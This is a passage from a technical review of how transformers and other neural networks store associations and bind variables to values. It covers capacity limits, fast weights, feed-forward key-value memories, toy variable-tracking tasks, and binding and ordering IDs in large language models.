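Whether one matrix behaves like a set of registers depends on its keys. With the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), each value has its own column, and overwriting that column changes nothing else. Any other pair of keys at right angles works equally well, although each value is then spread over both columns and stored along a direction instead of in a single column. When keys overlap, the items share storage and the isolation test gradually fails, because the network's chosen answer can stay the same while the vector behind it shifts.

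### How many associations fit

A space with d dimensions can hold only d keys at right angles to one another, so a d × d matrix that stores each association separately can hold only d of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that if the keys can overlap, and the keys and values point in random directions, the number of associations can grow almost in proportion to d², the number of weights.

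One weight matrix can store many associations because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles. In d dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d is 1,000. When the network scores a wrong answer, each stored item contributes the product of two such overlaps, which is about 1/d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With n items, these contributions typically add up to about √n/d, while the right answer scores about 1.

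But the right answer has to outscore the strongest competitor, and the largest of n random scores is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size. Setting that largest score equal to the right answer's score of 1 gives d² = 2n ln n. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the exact limit for very large matrices with random keys and values. With fewer associations than the limit, some matrix almost certainly ranks every right answer first, and with more, almost certainly none does.

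The plain sum of outer products reaches only d² = 8n ln n, about a quarter of the best possible load. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain the difference. In the plain sum, the scores of the right answers vary widely, and the memory fails when the lowest drop below the scores of competing answers. The best weights raise each right answer's score just above its competitors' scores, so they waste little capacity on raising scores that are already high enough.

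For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, the formulas give roughly these numbers:

| What the matrix has to do | Associations |
|---|---|
| Keep every item in a separate slot | 1,000 |
| Rank every right answer first, using the plain sum | 13,000 |
| Rank every right answer first, using the best weights | 46,500 |
| Put nearly every right answer in the top tenth | 246,000 |

The last row uses a formula that Barnfield and colleagues derived for a weaker kind of retrieval, which may be enough when later layers can refine the result. All figures except the first are approximate, because the formulas are exact only as d grows without limit. In simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues, trained matrices of moderate size stored more than the theory predicts.

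The number of associations a weight matrix can store depends heavily on what counts as retrieval. A Hopfield network, a classic associative memory, has to reproduce each stored pattern rather than pick an answer from a list, and with d units it can hold only about 0.14d patterns, or about 140 with 1,000 units.

When a matrix of one million weights stores associations in separate slots, each association has 1,000 weights to itself. At the limit of 46,500 associations, each one is spread over all the weights, and there are only about 21 weights per association. Training a network to store many facts may therefore favor shared weights, even though separate slots would make the facts easier to edit individually.

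A hidden layer can reduce interference further. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a feed-forward layer can generally be rewritten as an outer-product memory whose keys have first passed through the hidden layer. In the paper's simplest design, the hidden layer approximately squares the overlap between keys, so an overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.36 and one of 0.03 becomes about 0.001. For random keys and values, the number of weights this design needs to store F facts grows as F log F, the slowest growth that information theory allows.

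Keys and values inside a language model tend to cluster. The capacity formula of Garcia and colleagues penalizes crowded keys and crowded values, and adds a further penalty when the facts that a query wrongly activates are also the easiest to confuse with the right answer. An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), introduced a measure of how easily a decoder can tell the values apart. This measure accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the layer size needed to store a set of facts.

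A layer can also store a fact that the rest of the transformer cannot use. Garcia and colleagues trained a small attention layer, froze it, and attached feed-forward layers of different widths that already held a set of facts. A layer had stored all the facts once it was wide enough to give the right answer for every exact key. But the complete model remained less accurate until the right answers scored clearly higher than the wrong ones, because attention supplies only an approximate key. The error in that key grew with the number of irrelevant tokens in the input. A small margin was also the problem for y after the change to x, when its lead had shrunk to 0.04.

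### The same matrix, written during a run

A weight matrix that stays fixed after training is an associative memory of the kind Gallistel criticised. The network can also use the matrix to bind variables to values, by adding outer products to it while processing an input. Smolensky's tensor product binding is this sum of outer products, with roles as keys and fillers as values.

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes a learnable version with two networks. The slow network's weights stay fixed after training. For each token, the slow network produces a key, a value and a query, and adds the outer product of the key and the value to the fast network's weights. These fast weights store information about the current input, and the query retrieves it. The system therefore has the separate read and write operations that Gallistel found missing from the known nervous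 system.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this scheme, which dates from the early 1990s, is equivalent to linear attention, a variant of attention without the softmax. Linear attention adds up the values of earlier tokens, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and the current query. By the formula for reading, this gives the same result as first summing the outer products into a matrix and then multiplying that matrix by the query. The model can therefore discard the individual keys and values and keep one matrix of fixed size, however long the text is.

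Simple addition causes trouble when a variable changes. If the text says "x = 5" and later "x = 8", the memory contains both values under the same key. In the example, the codes for 5 and 8 cancel out, leaving (0, 0.6), which is pure interference from y, so the network answers 3. Schlag and colleagues replaced addition with a delta rule:

M_new = M + β (v − Mk) kᵀ

The slow network sets the rate β at each step. With β = 1 and a key of length 1, the update is the same as the rank-one update from the previous example. It replaces 5 with 8 and has the same side effect on y.

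The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) warns that linear attention may exceed its capacity once the text has more tokens than the keys have dimensions. Beyond that point the keys must overlap, so the memory can no longer return every value cleanly. The limit of Barnfield and colleagues is much looser, but it concerns only whether the right value scores highest, which can still happen when keys overlap. The next layer receives the whole mixture of values, not just the highest-scoring one, so interference can matter well before the ranking fails.

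Softmax attention reduces the interference by enlarging the differences between scores. In the example, x's query scores 1 on its own key and 0.6 on y's key. If the model's learned matrices scale these scores up to 10 and 6, the softmax gives 98.2% of the weight to x and 1.8% to y, so the read returns about (0.98, 0.02) instead of (1, 0.6). Gershman and colleagues note that returning only the best match would be ideal without noise, but with noise, a small error in the query could retrieve the wrong item.

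Standard softmax attention's sharper read requires more memory, because the model must keep a separate key and value for each token and cannot merge them all into one small matrix. This makes the storage more like a set of registers. Replacing the value at one position leaves every other stored value unchanged, although reads meant for other positions may still include a little of the new value.

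### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Leaving out the constant terms, the output of a feed-forward layer is

σ(k₁ · h) v₁ + σ(k₂ · h) v₂ + … + σ(kₘ · h) vₘ

Here h is the residual stream, the keys are the rows of the layer's first matrix, and the values are the columns of its second. Each of the m hidden units (neurons) has one key and one value. The formula closely resembles attention, except that the keys and values are fixed weights and the coefficients don't have to sum to one.

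In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what these keys and values contain in a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In lower layers the passages often ended with the same word, while in upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

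To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues converted each one into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the upper layers, the top token matched the next token of the key's most activating passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with about 0.0004% by chance. The keys and values are therefore clearly related, but few neurons work as simple entries linking a passage to its next word.

The layer's output usually combines many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron, so examining neurons one at a time would often not reveal what the layer predicts.

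Newer models use a more complex hidden layer in which one signal controls how much of another passes through, but the key-value description still fits. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared individual neurons with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into simpler parts. In one test, they trained classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from a few neurons or features. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 87.6% with neurons and 87.9% with autoencoder features. However, it was 83.7% with neurons from a model with random weights, so most of this score doesn't depend on anything the model learned.

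The idea that each neuron holds one fact also conflicts with results on capacity, because it would limit a layer with m neurons to about m facts, and Garcia and colleagues show that shared storage can hold many more. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI models, cites a hypothesis that imprecise matching in feed-forward layers makes unrelated facts more likely to share a key. A neuron's key and value are easy to locate, but this doesn't show that they hold a single fact.

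The term "key-value memory" can suggest more about a layer's function than the formula supports. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same notation for neurons involved in arithmetic. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training, whether it recalls capitals, adds numbers or corrects grammar. Each training step adds to the weights the outer product of an error signal and the input that produced it, so the inputs act as keys and the error signals as values.

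Another difficulty is that earlier layers have already processed the residual stream that a feed-forward layer receives as its query. *MemoryLLM* (2026) argues that the range of possible queries is hard to interpret because researchers have to search large amounts of text to work out what activates a key. An editor of a language model has to estimate the keys from samples, whereas the keys in the memory with x and y were known in advance, which made it easy to calculate how a write affected every other item.

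Transformers can store facts in their attention weights as well as in their feed-forward layers. Nichani and colleagues constructed one-layer transformers that answer questions about a subject and a relation, such as what a country's capital is. They proved that either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights can hold all the answers if there are enough weights. When they trained such models, extra capacity in one part could make up for a shortage in the other. The key-value form of feed-forward layers therefore doesn't establish that a particular fact is stored there.

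## What small networks learn when a task requires variables

A transformer has the parts it needs to bind variables during a run, but the same parts can support shortcuts that often give the right answer without binding. To see whether training produces binding or shortcuts, researchers train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks and examine their errors and activations. Wu and colleagues did this with their 12-layer transformer.

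### A transformer that reads 17-line programs

Each program consists of 16 assignments and a query. An assignment gives a variable, named by one of 26 letters, either a digit or the value of an earlier variable. A shortened program might be:

b = 8, d = 2, q = b, e = d, z = q, what is z?

The network has to follow a chain of three assignments, from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. The lines for d and e are distractors. In the actual programs, the query ends with a colon, and the network has to produce the right digit after it.

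The queried chains contained one to four assignments, with equal numbers of each. Wu and colleagues found in early trials that simpler programs let the network avoid binding, for example by choosing the digit at the start of the longest chain. They therefore made long distractor chains common. When a new line referred to an earlier variable, they chose the variable with probability proportional to the cube of its chain's length, so a chain of three was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. They trained the network, which had 37.8 million parameters, on 450,000 programs and tested it on 49,000 others.

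Accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps it stayed at about 12%, close to chance, while the network learned only that the answer is a digit. It then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000, while the network usually answered with the digit on line 1, or the digit on line 2 if there was one. Line 1 always contains a digit, because there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains tend to start near the top. The network was therefore right on more than 90% of programs whose answer was on line 1, and on about 65% of those whose answer was on line 2. After step 14,000 accuracy climbed to 99% and eventually to more than 99.9%, regardless of the answer's position or the chain's length.

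Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues removed 10% of the variable-digit combinations from the training programs. The network learned just as well, so it had not simply memorised which letters go with which digits.

The network in *Assign and Add* also learned to look up variables late, after it had mastered adding plain numbers. The same feed-forward layer then did the adding in both cases, and attention only had to deliver the right numbers to it. The network handled all sums of two variables only if training included at least one such sum for every five sums without variables.

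Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason why networks learn shortcuts first. Training adjusts a position's score in proportion to the share of attention the softmax already gives it. If a distracting position scores 5 higher than the right one, the right one gets about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the attention. If the distracting position scores 10 higher, the right one gets about 0.005%, and training hardly changes its score even though the answers are wrong. In a small transformer trained on artificial code, Zhao and Du saw attention stay on symbols such as "=" and ";" at first, and accuracy rose as attention to the variables overtook attention to those symbols. A head fixed on the first line of a program could get stuck in the same way, although their experiment concerned punctuation rather than line position.

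### Following one value through the network

Wu and colleagues traced a value's route through the network by running interchange interventions on a program containing b = 8, q = b and z = q, with a query for z. The source program had a different digit in place of the 8, and they swapped in its activations one site at a time to see where the new digit affected the output.

The value starts at the position of the 8. Head 5 in layer 6, with some help from head 7 in layer 7, moves it to the b in "q = b". Three heads in layers 7, 8 and 9 move it to the q in "z = q" and then to the z in the query. In layer 11, three more heads move it to the colon, where the network produces its answer. One head in layer 8 takes part in both middle steps, so the network reuses some of its components for different links in the chain, as a program reuses a subroutine.

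In the successful swaps of number and name subspaces, Wu and colleagues looked on the right-hand side of each line for both the number and the left-hand variable's name. In "b = 8", the vector at the position of the 8 thus holds the value 8 and the label b in separate subspaces, much like an entry in a key-value memory. The vectors for different digits and names were mixed together early in training and gradually separated into distinct clusters.

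Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. The swaps support this insofar as they identify a site that later layers use. But the network copies the value from line to line, so a write to the position of the 8 has to come before the heads in layers 6 and 7 read it. A later write would presumably have no effect on this route. The swaps also involved only the queried chain, so they don't show whether a write to one variable changes the answers for the others.

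The early shortcut also survives in the finished network. When the answer is on line 1, the first layers usually move the digit straight to the colon, well before the heads that follow chains act. Swapping the vector at the colon after this step changed the answer in more than 80% of such programs, from the second phase to the end of training. The general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when the shortcut would be wrong. Changing the digit at its own position in layer 6 would not affect this route, because the digit has already reached the colon.

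The two routes produce clearly different results only when programs are unusually long or short. Wu and colleagues tested programs from 2 to 25 lines long. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, because the shortcut works only near the training length.

Chains of four assignments are harder to explain. The network answers them almost perfectly, but the interventions trace the value only as far as the second line of the chain. The value may travel by several routes at once, so that no single swap changes the answer. The network also solves chains of up to 13 assignments if the answer is not near the top of the program. Attention moves information between positions only once per layer, so a 12-layer network cannot pass a value down 13 lines one line at a time. Either some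 steps skip lines, or these programs are easier than they look. If they have the usual 16 assignments, a 13-assignment chain leaves only three lines that could supply a competing digit.

Finally, Wu and colleagues checked whether the network keeps a complete table of variables, as a register machine does. They trained probes to recover the values of all 26 letters from the vector at the end of each line. In the best layer, the probes got 30.87% of the assigned values right and the full table right only 8.90% of the time. This is evidence against the network executing the program line by line and updating a stored state. It is weaker evidence against separate storage, because a transformer can leave each value at its own position and read it from there.

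### When networks learn roles and when they learn tokens

Wu and colleagues designed their programs so that shortcuts would fail. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data and the architecture to find out which determines whether a network learns anything like variables. In their main task, the network sees one example of a three-word pattern, then the first two words of another, and has to complete the second in the same way. After "cat dog cat, sun moon" the answer is "sun", because the example follows the rule ABA, where A and B are roles that any word can fill. After "cat dog dog, sun moon" the answer is "moon", because the rule is ABB. The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of English words.

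Li and Webb first trained a transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. Three attention heads in its first layer identified the rule. At the third word, they attended to the earlier occurrence of the same word and produced similar output for all examples of a rule, even when the words differed. The later layers held the two query words in separate subspaces and rotated these according to the rule, so that the correct word ended up where the network reads its output.

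To test whether a network uses roles, Li and Webb tried to swap them. They averaged the residual stream at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words to get e_B. Since the words are the same in both sets, the difference between the averages reflects the rule. On a new ABA prompt they changed the vector z at the third word, in every layer, as follows:

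z_new = z − e_A + e_B

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network gives the other rule's answer after the intervention, such as "moon" instead of "sun". A high flip rate means the network represents the role separately from the words and uses it to choose the answer. In effect, the intervention overwrites a variable with two possible values.

Li and Webb generally measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy. It depended strongly on the training data:

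| What varied | Least diverse data | More diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 examples: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words tied to one role | All words: near 0% | No words: 98% |

The networks trained on 200 examples learned those examples but failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is expected. The other rows are more informative because even networks with a low flip rate could answer new prompts correctly.

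The last row comes from training sets in which some words appeared only as A and others only as B. When this applied to every word, a network could solve the task without comparing any words. It could learn that "cat" is an A word and "dog" a B word, and choose the first query word whenever the third word was an A word. As the share of such words rose from none to all, accuracy on new prompts of the same kind stayed close to perfect, but the flip rate fell from 98% to almost zero.

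A second task came closer to binding variables to values. The network read sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall". The intervention replaced the average vector for a query about the first pair with the average vector for a query about the second. A flip meant the network returned the other person's attribute, so the intervention worked like redirecting a pointer. The flip rate was 100% when words could serve as either names or attributes, and 44% when every word had a fixed role in training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five, and at or near 100% with all larger vocabularies.

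Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence in *In-Context Algebra* that the data matter. They trained small transformers on multiplication facts from finite groups, which are sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. They reassigned the symbols to the elements in every sequence, so a symbol's meaning could be worked out only from the other facts in that sequence. The networks answered almost perfectly, even for groups they had not trained on, largely by using relations between symbols. For example, they copied the answer to "ab" when asked for "ba", or recognised from one fact that a symbol leaves others unchanged. In *Assign and Add*, where numbers always kept the same meaning, the network instead encoded each number as a set of waves and used these to add.

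### The reversed-role test

High accuracy does not show whether a network has learned roles or associations between tokens and roles. Li and Webb tested which it had learned by reversing the associations after training. In training, "cat" and "sun" might appear only as A, and "dog" and "moon" only as B. The test includes prompts such as "dog cat dog, moon sun", where the right answer is "moon". A network that compares words still recognises the ABA pattern, but one that treats "dog" as the sign of an ABB example chooses the last word, "sun".

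Networks trained with a vocabulary of 100 and a fixed role for every word failed this test, despite high accuracy on ordinary prompts. Networks with larger vocabularies passed, even when every word had a fixed role in training. Memorising each word's role takes more resources as words are added, while comparing two words takes about the same amount.

One reversal doesn't rule out every use of associations, however. A network could also learn to output whichever query word belongs to the same group as the third word. On "dog cat dog, moon sun" it would answer "moon", which is correct, because "dog" and "moon" were both B words in training. Reversing only the query would expose this shortcut, because on "cat dog cat, moon sun" the network would answer "sun" when the rule requires "moon". A thorough test would include both kinds of reversal and an intervention on the activations.

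The result also depends on when researchers run the test. With vocabularies of 50 and 100, Li and Webb kept training long after accuracy had reached its ceiling, and the flip rate eventually rose sharply. At a vocabulary of 50, this took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95% accuracy. The change resembles grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly begins to generalise after much more training. But here the network already answered new prompts correctly, so the switch did not show in its accuracy. A far smaller network, with two layers and about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% by the time it reached 95% accuracy, though it took longer to reach that accuracy. Li and Webb suggest that it had too little capacity for the statistical solution.

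Further training can make a network rely less on variables. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two labelled images followed by a third image to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. The network could copy the label from the sequence or rely on the class's usual label, which stayed the same throughout training. Their version of the reversed-role test swapped the two images' usual labels. Early in training the network followed the labels in the sequence, but later it switched almost completely to the usual ones, although it still needed the third image's usual label to appear somewhere in the sequence.

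Singh and colleagues never penalised their networks for associating an image with its label, whereas Li and Webb trained their small-vocabulary networks mostly on words that could fill either role. That difference may explain why the two studies found opposite trends, but the tasks and networks also differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues could make the copying strategy last by using the same image in the example and the query, instead of two images from one class. Training time is therefore a poor guide to which strategy a network will end up with.

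### How much the architecture matters

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seem suited to variables. They gave every position its own feed-forward weights, forced queries, keys and values to use the same matrix, or replaced the dot product between queries and keys with a small learned network. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the flip rate was 100% for the first two changes and about 90% for the third. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all the words as one long vector, reached 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not the architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms.

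Li and Webb drew their test words from the training vocabulary, so the network had already learned a useful vector for each of them. Their result is therefore compatible with the older finding that such networks fail to apply a rule to new symbols. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) that plain multilayer perceptrons trained by standard methods do not generalise to symbols absent from training, however much data they get. Transformers can if they are trained on enough diverse examples and the answer is a fixed label such as "same" or "different". They still have trouble when they must output the new symbol itself.

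Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found another obstacle. They trained transformers on logic problems and tested them with variable names that had never occurred in training. Many transformers use one vector per token for both reading and producing it, and Lazić and colleagues showed that the vectors of unused tokens move towards one another. Under ordinary gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance between two of these vectors by at most

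1 − λη + ηr²p

η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, r is the maximum length of the network's final vector, and p is the highest probability the network gives to either token. As the network learns that the tokens never occur, p approaches zero and the distance shrinks at every step. For example, if λη is 0.0001, 50,000 steps reduce the distance to less than 1% of its original value. Two new variable names then act as almost identical keys, so the network can hardly distinguish them.

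Lazić and colleagues overcame this by using diverse data, adding a head that copies input tokens directly to the output, and either freezing the token vectors or resetting them periodically. The copying head alone was not enough when a problem contained several new names. Diverse data is therefore the main cause of role-based solutions for familiar symbols, while architecture and training method matter more for symbols the network has never seen. A high flip rate in a multilayer perceptron shows only that the network uses a role, and Li and Webb note that how it does so is still unknown.

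### From small networks to language models

Large language models train on far more varied text than any of these networks, but they do not seem to learn a strong general mechanism for variables. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested 13 pretrained models on assignment chains like those of Wu and colleagues. With three chains in each program, the models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B chose the right value 83.5% of the time for chains of three lines and 54% for chains of four.

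Yet the models already contained most of what the task requires. Jin and colleagues added a small trainable module to one layer of Qwen3-8B, with fewer than 0.01% as many parameters as the model, and left all original weights unchanged. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. The module works on each position separately, so all communication between lines still goes through the original attention heads. It starts a relay that passes information about which chain a line belongs to from earlier lines to later ones. When Jin and colleagues blocked attention from each line to the one it refers to, accuracy fell to chance.

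Earlier versions of another model, OLMo, suggest that this ability grows during pretraining without showing in the model's answers. The same procedure extended OLMo's reach to about 10 lines after 84 billion training tokens and about 24 after 336 billion, while the unmodified model never reached two. Accuracy made OLMo look less capable than it was, unlike in Li and Webb's biased networks, where it made the mechanism look too general.

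Qwen3-8B also stores the value differently from the small network. The value at the start of the chain stays at its original position until about layer 32 of 36, when the query copies it. Until then, information about where to find the value passes between lines instead of the value itself. Overwriting the value at its source could therefore change the answer until late in the run, whereas in Wu and colleagues' network the value has started moving by layer 6. On the rereading test, the large model is closer than the small one to a register machine with pointers.

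Reversed-role tests on large models have mostly used programming languages. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) swapped the meanings of two built-in Python functions, such as "len" and "print", and found that the language models of the time did not account for the swap. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gave models the formal rules of a language in which familiar keywords had exchanged meanings. This reduced accuracy far more than replacing the keywords with unfamiliar ones did. These failures show that old associations can override a new binding, as in the small networks trained with fixed roles. They don't show that the models lack variables, because "print" has the same meaning in almost every program in the training data, while a letter such as x has no fixed meaning to override.

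Some small-network results are more likely than others to carry over to large models. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments apply to large-scale pretraining, but they cite language-model studies with a similar order of events. In one, attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, just before performance improved rapidly. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared heads that attend to the previous token in language models of four sizes, each trained from several random starts. These heads developed along similar paths in all the models, but their locations were less consistent. An editor will therefore probably have to find the relevant heads again in each model.

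The mechanism can also change with scale. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers on a single task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They learned a simpler circuit than GPT-2 Small uses for the same task, perhaps because GPT-2 Small has to perform many other tasks with the same weights. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang et al., 2025) found three kinds of heads in pretrained models. The first converts words to roles, the second continues the pattern of roles, and the third turns the resulting role back into a word. Li and Webb's small networks developed only the first kind and used the rotation of subspaces for the rest.

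## How large language models tag and fetch the entities in a text

Pretrained language models struggle with long chains of assignments, but almost any text requires a simpler kind of binding. To answer "Ann" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model has to register which person goes with which food, not just which people and foods appear. The pairing exists only in the activations, like the 5 in "x = 5".

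### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

A model could record a pairing by adding matching tags to its two members. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models do this, and called the tags binding IDs. In the example, "Pete" and "jam" would carry tag 0, while "Ann" and "pie" would carry tag 1. To answer the question, the model would find the person whose tag matches the tag on "pie".

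In this account, the vector at a word is the sum of a part for the word and a part for the tag. If pair number k consists of an entity e and an attribute a, their vectors are

f_E(e) + b_E(k) and f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The two tags b_E(k) and b_A(k) can be different vectors, as long as later layers can match them.

Feng and Steinhardt tested the idea on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name one person's city. When they replaced the activations at "France" with those of a country from another text, the model gave the new country's capital for Alice and still gave Bangkok for Bob. The binding therefore passes the isolation test with two pairs. But they held the activations at the later names and countries fixed, so the result doesn't show whether a change at one country would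 normally spread to the words after it.

Feng and Steinhardt also changed the tags without changing the words. They subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the individual countries and leaves only the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's gives each country the other's tag. Accuracy on the original pairings then fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second, because the model now swapped the two cities. When they swapped the people's tags as well, the tags matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

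The tags are points in a continuous space, and the model can confuse tags that are close together. When two pairs had nearly the same tag, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy was high again when the tags were far apart, even if Feng and Steinhardt had constructed them by combining real tags. Tags also carry over between tasks. In a version of the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 33%, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the interventions worked better in larger models. In one question-answering task, however, the model bound entities in a different way.

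*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) examines what the tags encode. The texts in the study listed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and ended with a query such as "Box Z contains the". Dai and colleagues collected the vectors at the box's name in the query and computed the direction along which these vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes were arranged along this direction in the order in which the text introduced them. Dai and colleagues call a box's place in this order its ordering ID.

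Moving the vector along this direction changed the answer. For Box Z, which held the coffee, one step produced "stone" and two steps produced "map", the second and third objects in the list. Three steps produced "map" again instead of "coat", the fourth object. Four steps produced "string", the correct fifth object. Dai and colleagues explain that each ordering ID occupies a range of values, so a step can end in the same range or skip one. With numbered memory cells, adding 1 to address 12 always gives 13.

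The ordering ID depends on how many items came before, not how many tokens. Filler words at the start of the text moved every box to a later token position, but a box's value along the direction was closely related to its place in the list and almost unrelated to its token position. The order also appeared when the text mentioned the objects and boxes without putting any object in any box. An ordering ID therefore mainly records an item's place in the order of mention. A model can bind two items by matching their ordering IDs, but the IDs alone don't show that the text relates the items.

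### Lookbacks

Prakash and colleagues worked out how a model gets from ordering IDs to an answer. In their stories, one character fills a container with a drink, a second character fills another container with a different drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model repeatedly uses a procedure that they call a lookback:

1. An early token carries a source reference, such as the ordering ID of a character.
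2. Attention copies the reference to a later token that holds information the model may need. The copy serves as an address, and the information beside it is the payload.
3. Attention also copies the reference to a token near the end of the prompt, where it serves as a pointer.
4. An attention head converts the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because both come from the same reference, their dot product is high and the head attends to the token with the address.
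5. The head copies the payload to the end of the prompt.

Suppose Bob pours beer, Carla then pours coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in her container. It answers with two lookbacks. By the middle layers, the token "coffee" holds the ordering IDs of Carla and the container, which together form its address. The token's payload is another ordering ID, which marks coffee as the second drink. The question supplies pointers to Carla and the container, and the first lookback uses them to bring the payload to the last token. The second lookback uses that ID as its pointer, finds the token with the same ID and returns the word "coffee".

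A model processes the story before the question, so its processing of the story can't depend on what the question will be. Prakash and colleagues suggest that leaving labelled entries in the text is therefore more useful than preparing an answer to every possible question.

To separate the pointer from the payload, they paired this story with another that had the same question. In the second story, Carla comes first and pours tea, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. They replaced the vector at the first story's last token with the one from the second story, one layer at a time, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With swaps after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. With swaps between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story.

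As in the earlier example with two programs, the answer belongs to neither input, which suggests that the vector held a pointer to the first drink and that a later layer used it to look up the drink in the first story. A vector that contained only Carla's name would have produced "coffee", because Carla pours coffee in that story. Damage to the vector is an unlikely explanation for the wrong answers, because it would hardly produce "beer" consistently in one range of layers and "tea" in the next. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of indirection. It also indicates that the model retrieves the drink from the story late in the run, since the last token doesn't hold the drink itself until after layer 52.

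Prakash and colleagues traced the earlier stages in the same way. The model stores the ordering IDs of characters and containers at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34, and the addresses and payloads at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. Changing the ordering IDs at the character and container tokens made the model answer with the other drink only if the researchers froze the activations at the drink tokens. Without the freeze, the change reached both the address and the pointer, which still matched, so the answer stayed the same. Changing a tag at its source may therefore leave the binding intact.

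A third lookback appears when the story says that one character can see the other. If Bob can see Carla, he should know what is in her container, and otherwise the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues took activations from a story with visibility and put them into a story without it. Replacing only the activations at the visibility sentence changed "unknown" to the drink in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those at the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did. They infer that in these layers the visibility sentence holds the address and the later tokens hold the pointer, so changing only one breaks the match. Early evidence suggests that this lookback returns the ordering ID of the character being watched, but this is less certain.

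They also analysed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and they describe lookbacks as a pervasive pattern.

The three kinds of heads that Yang and colleagues found in pretrained models perform a similar lookup for abstract patterns. In "cat dog cat, sun moon", the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads identify A as the next role, and the retrieval heads convert A into "sun". This last step is dereferencing, where A is the variable and "sun" is its current value. Li and Webb point out that the symbol abstraction heads do what researchers had deliberately built into an earlier architecture, the Abstractor.

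### Position, words and direct pointers

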